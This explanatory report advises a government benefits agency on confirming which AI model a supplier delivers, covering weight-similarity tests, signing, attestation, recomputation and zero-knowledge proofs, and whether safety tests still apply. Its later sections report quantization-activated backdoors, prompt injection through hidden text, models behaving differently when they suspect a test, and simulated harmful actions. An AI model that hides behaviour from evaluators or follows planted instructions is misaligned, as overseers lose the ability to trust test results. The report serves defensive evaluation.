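The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families. In all but six cases, the probability of a chance match was at most about one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had escaped detection only by damaging the models. The test also indicated that one of the Pythia models, which researchers use to study training, was trained on a different version of the dataset than its official documentation stated.

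The main obstacle is that the test requires the training data in its original order, which commercial developers rarely share. The developer could run the test itself, or reveal the order of a harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. An agency that suspects a supplier of hiding a fine-tuned copy of Model C could ask Model C's developer for help. The developer would have a commercial reason to agree, but also a reason to want a positive result, so the agency should have someone else repeat the calculation. The test also takes many queries. The researchers used 100,000 tokens for one model family and five million for the other.

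| Test | What it needs | Reported result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Which model came first |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights of two models with the same shape | Separated all 97 pairs of small models | Models of different shapes |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights and a database of possible parents | 13 of 13 parents, no false alarms in 107 comparisons | Parents outside the database |
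| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from suspect, parent and controls | Found 80–90% of relationships; 5–10% of its reports were wrong | Heavily altered models, deliberate evasion |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's training order and many queries | Very strong evidence for all but six of 40-odd models | Parents whose training order is secret |

### Distillation copies no weights

A company can also copy another model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the other model's (the teacher's) answers. If the student starts from random weights, the three weight tests detect no relationship, which is correct by their definition. Thakur and Khoury checked this by distilling several small models, and the students scored close to zero against their teachers. DeepSeek trained Llama models on R1's answers, so such a test should identify Llama as their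 parent and detect no trace of R1.

If one model (the student) learned to write like another (the teacher), comparing their answers may reveal a resemblance, but it can't easily show the cause. The student's developer may have deliberately trained it on the teacher's answers, both models may have learned from the same books, or the student's training data may have included teacher answers posted on the web.

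Distillation is now a dispute between governments. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). Distillation is indeed common, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, so a company that does this can breach its contract.

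What the Korean rule excludes depends heavily on its wording. A team that trained a model from random weights on Qwen's answers would meet the ministry's minimum condition, even though it might depend on Alibaba far more than Naver did with one borrowed encoder. Ryu's additional demand that teams use data they have secured independently might exclude such a model, depending on whether answers bought or collected from a foreign model count as a team's own data.

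Whether distillation should concern a buyer depends on the risk. Malicious code in the teacher's weights file does not pass to the student, but a tendency to refuse certain questions or give a government's preferred version of history can. The buyer can test for such a tendency without knowing where it came from. It is harder for the buyer to comply with a legal ban that covers distilled models, because the evidence of distillation is mostly in other companies' records. The student's developer has the training data, and the teacher's developer can see which accounts sent millions of requests but not what their owners did with the answers.

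An agency that needs to know whether one model was built from another should ask the supplier to name in writing every model whose answers it used for training, and to keep that data and a record of its sources for the length of the contract. The agency can check the supplier's answer against its bills, because a company that paid to generate millions of training examples will normally have invoices from whoever ran the teacher model.

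## Can hardware or cryptography prove which model ran?

If an agency receives a model's weights, a digital signature can prove that they are the files the developer released. If the model runs on a host's machines, the agency has no files to check, so it needs a signed report from the host's processor, a trusted party to recompute some of the answers, or a mathematical proof of which model ran.

### When the agency has the weights

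Suppose the benefits agency buys the open-weight Model C from a reseller and runs it on its own servers. The agency receives a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes (tokens). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing all of these together. The developer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else has.

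The agency uses the developer's public certificate to check the signature, then hashes the files it received and compares each result with the manifest. If the reseller has quantized the weights or edited one line of the configuration, a hash won't match.

A signature protects against a distributor altering the model only if the buyer checks it properly, although CoSAI considers that risk "completely eliminated". A dishonest reseller can sign altered files with its own key, so the agency has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept and get the certificate from the developer. It should also repeat the check just before the server loads the model, in case somebody has changed the files since delivery.

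A valid signature doesn't show how well the model works or whether someone tampered with it before the developer signed it. The signature also stops matching if an integrator fine-tunes the model, even with the agency's approval. The integrator then has to sign the new version, preferably with a reference to the parent model's signature.

Model-signing tools are fairly new. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of an open-source signing program. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a standard signature format that works with any type of model file. The program's October 2025 release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), was still labeled "alpha".

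According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One example is Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature buyers check with NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature therefore shows that a copy matches the one NVIDIA published, but the buyer has to trust that NVIDIA got it from Meta unaltered.

### Remote attestation, step by step

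With a hosted model, the host's own processor can do the hashing and signing. Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain how the main processor and the graphics chips (GPUs) work together. The process has six steps:

1. The host starts the model server inside an enclave, an isolated part of the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host's own operating system never receives. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to the GPU's memory and its connection to the processor.
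2. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The model server, which is part of that software, then hashes the weights and adds the result to the record.
3. The agency sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor returns a report containing the hashes and the nonce, signed with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The GPU provides its own signed report.
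5. The agency checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and makes sure the nonce is the one it sent. It compares the software hash with a published value, and the weights hash with the one the developer published.
6. The server includes its own public key in the report. The agency encrypts its requests with that key, so only the server it has just checked can read them.

Without the nonce, a host could run Model A once, save the report and show it to customers for months. Skipping the last step would let the host show a genuine report from one machine while using another to answer customers.

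The agency can trust the hash of the weights only if it trusts the program that computed the hash, because a dishonest program could hash Model A and then load a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues therefore want the server's code, though not necessarily the weights, to be public, so that anyone can inspect the code and confirm that it produces the published software hash.

### What the report leaves out

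A successful check proves that a genuine chip started known software in an enclave, and that this software loaded weights with a particular hash. An 8-bit copy of the model has a different hash, so the check can detect it even though tests of the model's answers often miss it. But some servers can quantize a model after loading it, so the inspected code and settings have to prevent that.

An attestation report certifies which software is installed but not what the device computes afterwards, so it doesn't cover any individual answer (*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, 2026). *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a second signed statement that ties the hash of the weights to the system prompt, the input and the output. An agency could keep this statement with each case file and produce it if a claimant appealed.

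These receipts matter for the benefits assistant because the integrator's application, which chooses the model, probably runs outside the enclave. If only Model A's server has an enclave, the integrator can send one letter in twenty to a cheaper model on an ordinary machine, and every report about Model A's server will still be true. To catch this, the agency needs either a receipt for each answer or an attested enclave for the routing software too.

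A model can pass attestation and still misread pay slips. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running a benchmark inside an attested machine and tying the score to the hash of the weights. The agency would then know, without seeing the weights, that the model it is using earned that score, but it would not know how the model handles the agency's documents.

If the developer of a closed model publishes no hash, the agency can still compare each report with the first one to see whether the host has since replaced the model.

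### Speed and availability

Attestation slows the model down only slightly when the host configures it well. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without this protection. The protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request. The first figure matters more to a busy commercial host.

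Asad and Grunseid tested newer B200 GPUs in 2026 and measured a loss of about 1.5% for a large model on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Unsuitable software settings raised the loss to 30–40%, partly because every command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test that imitated a language model, sending 181 separate commands per step made each step take 2.4 times as long as without protection. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, and they did not measure the system's security or how long attestation takes.

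Cloud providers already rent out protected machines. Microsoft's Azure, for example, has offered them with H100s since 2024. An agency that rents one and loads an open-weight model can go through all six steps itself. If it buys answers from a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, it has to rely on whatever evidence the service provides. It is unclear whether any government cloud gives agencies a signed hash of the weights behind Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, so an agency that wants this hash should ask for a sample report before it signs a contract.

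Receipts for individual answers seem to be rarer still. Sharif, who proposes a standard for them in a 2026 internet draft, writes that no production system signs its outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is researching and building attested servers, so that customers' data is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. The same technology could show customers which model is answering, but only if the host shares the evidence with them.

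### Recomputing a sample of answers

The agency can also ask someone with an authentic copy of the model to check some of the answers. Rerunning the model and comparing the text isn't enough, because small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations can change the text even when the model is the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was given the same input 1,000 times, with all randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

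*TOPLOC* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal calculations. The host saves a fingerprint of these calculations as it generates an answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker passes the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints, allowing for small differences. In its developers' tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, who have a competing method, found that TOPLOC's single threshold failed to detect minor changes such as quantization.

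A host can also cheat by having a cheap model write the answer and then running the text through the genuine model once to produce the fingerprint. This could save the host money because, by Karvonen and colleagues' own figures, a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. They nevertheless argue that cheating this way would cost as much as honest service.

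Their main method, Token-DiFR, prevents this by checking how the host chose each token. Many servers make this choice by adding random noise to the model's score for every possible token and taking the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, T is the temperature, and g is noise generated from a starting number called the seed. If the host and the checker use the same seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the host was honest. When two tokens differ, the checker calculates the gap by subtracting the total for the host's token from its own highest total. Rounding usually causes small gaps, while a different model causes larger ones, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

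Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When they mixed types of GPU, it was poor at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model. They did not test models with 8-bit weights. A second version, which compares compressed internal calculations, detected a 4-bit copy within two tokens.

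Recomputation has a big advantage over test questions because the agency can choose which answers to check after the host has given them. The host can't reserve the genuine model for audits if any real letter may be checked later. Suppose the integrator diverts 5% of letters to a substitute model, and every checked answer is long enough to reveal the switch. A random sample of 59 answers then has a 95% chance of including at least one from the substitute (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

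The checker needs the weights, the full prompt and usually the seed. For an open-weight model, an agency can start today by sending questions at temperature zero, which requires no seed. For a closed model, Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that customers never have what they need to run the check. But the developer has the weights, and when an agency buys through an intermediary, the developer is usually not the firm under suspicion. The agency could send the developer a sample of prompts and answers to recompute, if the integrator disclosed its system prompt and the developer agreed. The agency would have to use invented letters or remove claimants' personal details before the letters first went to the host, because changing the text afterwards would spoil the comparison.

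### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that, like a hash, identifies one exact set of weights. It then produces a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, even years later, without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

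Broadly, the provider turns the model's calculations into polynomials that must be equal if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. If the checker picks one of p possible points at random, after the provider has committed to its calculations, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

d / p

Real systems use a very large p and many such checks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, or about one in 10³¹.

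Until recently, these proofs were far too slow to use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which says one reason for the work is that a routing service could secretly substitute a different model. Solberg built the second system, Sable. The table draws on Solberg and Song, and takes FlashProve's checking time from 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026).

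| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen models of about 32 billion parameters |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 71–93 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 111–500 MB |
| Time to check on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds | 19–56 seconds |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

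The two proving times use different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. An agency with 10,000 such requests a day would pay $640 a day to prove all of them, or $6.40 to prove a random 1%. But Sable suits only open-weight models, because its proofs would reveal closed weights after about 20,000 requests.

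FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top-ranked choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a host cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

Both systems also prove a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, whereas commercial services use floating-point numbers and round at each step. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary version at only 86.3% of positions. However, other models converted this way scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard exams. Song points out that an honest host running the ordinary version sometimes couldn't prove an answer it gave. To use these proofs, an agency would have to buy the whole-number version and test it on the agency's own documents.

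Song proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the ordinary calculation instead. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Does hardware close the gap?

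Cai and colleagues conclude that hardware can close the gap left by tests of a model's answers "more effectively" than software can. They are probably right about large hosted models. Attestation adds a few percent of overhead, while cryptographic proofs multiply the computation by 40 or more. Attestation can also detect a quantized copy without any test questions.

Song objects that attestation only moves the agency's trust to the chip maker, whose keys and firmware must be sound. That is still an improvement when the agency buys through an intermediary, because the integrator gains from secretly serving a cheaper model and NVIDIA does not. A government outside the United States may be more concerned about relying on the chip maker, since its evidence would depend on American companies.

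Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared protection doesn't cover sophisticated ones. Such attacks are a particular concern here because the host keeps the machines in its own building. But a physical attack takes much more effort than changing a line of configuration, and it would be hard to pass off as an honest mistake. A more immediate limit is that, according to Song, the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs.

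The agency also has to trust the developer that publishes the hash. Attestation can show that the host loaded the file the developer calls "Model A, version 2.1", but not that the developer tested that file. If the developer tested one version and published the hash of another, every check would still pass, much as Bradken's steel arrived with certificates that matched the order. The agency could ask the developer to sign a statement containing the test results and the hash of the exact weights tested. CoSAI's scheme allows for signed claims of this kind, and the signature would link the developer to any false claim.

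## Do the developer's safety tests still hold for the delivered system?

Even if the developer of Model A tested exactly the weights that the host is running, the results describe those weights only under the test's settings, such as the system prompt and which filters were on. The benefits assistant runs with different settings, and some of the results depend heavily on them.

### What a developer's safety report covers

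Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products with the same weights. Fable 5, for general use, has extra filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lifts some of them for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic notes which product it used for each test. Most results come from the final version of the model, but the expert exercises on biological weapons generally used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected the earlier and final versions to have similar capabilities but did not compare them directly.

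Whether a test included the developer's safeguards can change what the result means for a buyer. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the tests of the model as an agent left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agency that gets the production safeguards may therefore have a safer product than that result suggests. If a developer tested with its filters on and the delivered system lacks them, the system may be less safe than the result suggests.

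A report can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on June 9, 2026 and revised it two days later, partly because it had changed how one of the safeguards worked. A reseller that attached the first edition to its offer would have given the buyer an outdated description of that safeguard.

A claim that a model was "independently tested" needs the same care. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model could speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends (METR, 2026). METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, dated from September 23 and concerned an early version (METR, 2026). Both evaluations are useful for their purpose, but a benefits agency would learn little from either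 about its own assistant.

### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo some of that work even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to more than 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from less than 1% to at least 16% for a small Llama 2 model.

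Both models are long obsolete, but later work suggested why refusals are fragile. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with "I can't" normally refuses, while one that starts with "Sure" often complies. If an integrator trains Model A on thousands of case files in which every question gets a helpful answer, the model may learn to start its answers helpfully. The researchers preserved more of the safety training by restricting how much fine-tuning could change those first tokens.

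Fine-tuning on bad data can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class.

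In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad data, including wrong advice on health and law. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model's behaviour. An integrator has to notice the problem before it can make this repair, however. A few wrong decisions in last year's case files would probably not turn the benefits assistant hostile, but they could still teach it to make the same mistakes, and no test in the developer's report would detect this.

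The integrator can check for most of this by giving the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning. It should include requests unrelated to benefits work, because the damage in these experiments often appeared outside the training subject. Until someone makes this comparison, the developer's refusal rates apply only to the parent model.

### Quantization and the precision of the test

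Moderate quantization seems to do less harm. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models in five ways and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as privacy and fairness. Copies quantized to 4 bits largely kept the originals' scores, but those quantized to 3 bits did significantly worse. The models were small and are now old, so an agency can't assume that 4 bits is safe for the model it is buying. But the result suggests that an 8-bit copy, which tests of a model's answers often fail to detect, is a smaller safety concern than careless fine-tuning.

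The exception is a supplier that wants the copy to behave differently. Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so that 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Egashira, Vero and colleagues used this loss of detail in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They trained a model to misbehave, worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and then trained the bad behaviour out again within those limits. The full-precision model looked harmless, but quantizing it brought the bad behaviour back, such as writing insecure code.

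A developer that downloaded such a model could run every safety test on the full-precision weights and honestly report a good result. Only a test at the precision the agency receives would show the difference.

### Safeguards that belong to the developer's own app

Some of a model's safe behaviour comes from the instructions in the developer's own product. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discussed suicide or self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own website, and that it planned to address the problem when training future models.

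The benefits assistant would not have that system prompt, because the integrator writes its own. Claimants sometimes write about despair in letters to a benefits office, and a caseworker might ask the assistant to summarise such a letter or draft a reply. An integrator using Fable 5 at that time would have had to write and test a similar instruction. It could easily have missed the need for one if it looked only at the results for the finished app.

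Filters raise the same problem. Unless the integrator has set up a substitute model for requests that Fable 5's filters block, the same medical letter could get an answer on Anthropic's website and a refusal in the assistant. Test scores also change, because Fable 5 performs only about as well as the older substitute model on requests the filters block.

A dispute before the American midterm elections showed why it is necessary to measure whether such differences matter. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR, describes a study of seven chatbots by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and for Claude the figure was about one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the testers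 had used an API for part of the work. The non-profit said a separate internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Both statements may be true. A missing safeguard might not affect an answer about a registration deadline, which mostly depends on whether the chatbot finds current information. It could matter more when users ask the chatbot to recommend a candidate, a subject on which Anthropic had recently changed Claude.ai's default instructions. An agency can find out whether its own system's answers differ by sending the same test questions through the developer's app and the integrator's product.

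Safeguards can fail even in the complete product. Federal investigators got detailed plans for attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their guardrails, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). "All safeguards active" therefore describes only the configuration, and an agency still has to find out how well those safeguards work.

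### When the customer's identity changes the answer

A developer usually tests its model with neutral prompts, but an integrator often names the customer in the system prompt. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested whether this affects the security of the code a model writes. In May 2026 the company ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, using cloud services and local copies.

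In the main comparison, the researchers gave each model a programming task, such as building an administration console, with a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added the words "for a United States federal agency" without changing the task. They used several methods to score the code for exploitable flaws.

| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score with the US agency named |
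|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% |

Qwen's score more than doubled, which would be alarming in a government system. The flaws passed standard code review and showed up only under security testing. But Booz Allen found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. A model could have learned the pattern from its training data without any developer intending it.

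The smaller effects are much less certain. Booz Allen's technical appendix reports 3,389 runs, but only 1,016 received a vulnerability score because the models refused many requests. Five models, eight tasks and 27 prompt conditions make 1,080 combinations in English alone, so there was less than one scored run per combination on average. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek's 5% is a real effect. The company still counts it when concluding that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the government.

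The percentages also compare the federal agency only with an unnamed customer. The same figures for a Chinese agency or a local restaurant, both among the 27 conditions, would help show whether the models treat Americans worse. On refusals, the appendix states that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of a set of government tasks "in all cases", but no average refusal rate in its chart is above 80%.

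Booz Allen has an interest in the outcome. It is a large government contractor, it recommends banning Chinese models from government work, and it promotes its own testing in the same report. Later that June it announced a partnership with OpenAI (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*). Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

A second company, Hirundo, found a smaller effect in the same direction for Qwen3-Coder. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Hirundo employee Luria (2026) reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. When the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. Hirundo then altered the model's weights to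 remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as before.

Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so its result also needs independent replication. If the result is confirmed, an integrator can't rely on a better system prompt to correct this kind of fault, and a fine-tuned or altered copy can be safer than the model in the developer's report.

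An agency needs many runs to test for such behaviour, but Booz Allen warns that most corporate buyers try each version of a prompt only once. Suppose 20% of programs have a serious flaw when the prompt names no customer. If naming the agency raises that rate by 130%, to 46%, the agency needs about 50 programs per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it raises the rate by only 19%, to 23.8%, the agency needs about 1,850 per prompt. A small integrator can afford the first test, but the second requires automated scoring and a decent budget.

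### What the government's own testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It has no product to sell, but the government openly wants American models to win. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST.

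That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The result most relevant to the benefits assistant is on agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, a claimant could hide a sentence in white text in a letter, instructing the assistant to describe the claim as approved. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

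CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own computers (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Its results therefore apply quite directly to an integrator that hosts the same weights without additions, but less directly to a service that adds its own filters, since that service may be better or worse than the bare model.

CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why a buyer should look at who picked the tests. DeepSeek's own report placed the model close to the best American models. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing any results, and the model did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including a software engineering test whose questions were not public. A developer can give a flattering picture without falsifying anything by publishing only the tests on which its model did well.

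Test results can also depend on the language used. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese. If the subcontractor's translation model was derived from a model like this, an agency that tested it only on letters in Spanish could miss a tendency to soften or omit what a refugee from China had written.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI found weak safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology but possibly better resistance to hijacking than in other Chinese open-weight models. It also warned that whoever hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they score in tests. For those models, a good refusal score shows the agency how the original behaves, but the integrator decides whether to keep that behavior.

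These CAISI results don't confirm Booz Allen's main finding, because they measure different things. A model can resist hijacking well and still write worse code for a particular customer. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is a good reason to test both Chinese and American models with the real system prompt.

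### Models that suspect a test

Test results may also fail to predict ordinary use because the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and published results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

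A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic uses tools that read signals inside the model to look for cases where suspicion affects behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked those signals to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Buyers need that estimate because every safety score will be too good if the model is careful only during tests, though a model that flags a suspected test and then acts normally is no cause for concern.

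XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and its successor, Mythos 5.1, about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic cautioned that these simulations do not predict real-world behaviour.

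More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in a standard testing tool. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) also advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test.

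A benefits agency has an advantage over the developer here because it can test the assistant on real closed cases, with names and other personal details replaced. These cases have missing pages and contradictory dates, whereas invented ones tend to have tidy pay slips and letters that mention exactly the facts the question needs. This makes closed cases harder for the assistant to recognise as a test and closer to what it will have to read.

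Test results on honesty and obedience probably deserve less trust than results on ability. A model that infers it is being tested can follow rules more strictly or admit uncertainty more often, but the inference won't help it read a blurred pay slip that it otherwise couldn't.

### Which results carry over, and who can repeat the tests?

The table gives a judgment for the main kinds of result in a developer's report, assuming the agency has confirmed which model it is getting.

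| Developer's result | When it still applies | Who can retest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, such as of weapons | Mostly, if nobody has changed the weights | The developer and testers it admits; anyone with the hardware and expertise, for open-weight models |
| General ability on standard exams | Roughly, at the same precision and settings | Anyone with access to the model |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Only with the same weights, filters and system prompt | Integrator or agency |
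| Resistance to hidden instructions | Seldom, because it depends on the documents and tools | Integrator or agency |
| Honesty and obedience | With caution, even if nothing has changed | Developer for internal signals; integrator or agency for behaviour |
| Equal treatment of different customers | Only if the developer tested it | Integrator or agency |

The agency doesn't need to repeat all of the developer's safety tests. It has little use for its own study of biological weapons risk, for example, and couldn't do one properly, because the most informative tests use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Only the developer of a closed model can supply that version, so the agency has to rely on the developer's report and on the outside testers the developer chooses to admit.

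That access can vary from one release to the next. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release but did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance, eWeek reports. Open-weight models don't have this problem. AISI and CAISI could jointly assess Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon after its July 2026 release, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. Government test results may also stay inside the government. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then languished internally.

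According to NIST, CAISI has agreed with GSA to support evaluations at the purchasing stage for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models. These evaluations could spare agencies from each repeating the same general tests, but they would not cover the benefits assistant's system prompt, fine-tuning or document store, which only the integrator and the agency can test together.

The integrator is usually best placed to find the cause of a dangerous answer, because it can switch off one layer at a time. It can put the same question to the unmodified model, then add the systemprompt and the documents one at a time to see when the answer goes wrong. The agency normally sees only the finished product, so it can find the dangerous answer but needs the integrator's cooperation to learn the cause, and the integrator may have caused the problem.

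## What should a government test before it accepts an AI system, and afterwards?

The integrator can trace a dangerous answer to its cause, but it may have no reason to do so for the benefits agency unless the contract requires tests and sets consequences for failing them. The table gives a test plan for the benefits assistant, in the order the agency would carry it out. Another agency could reasonably choose different numbers.

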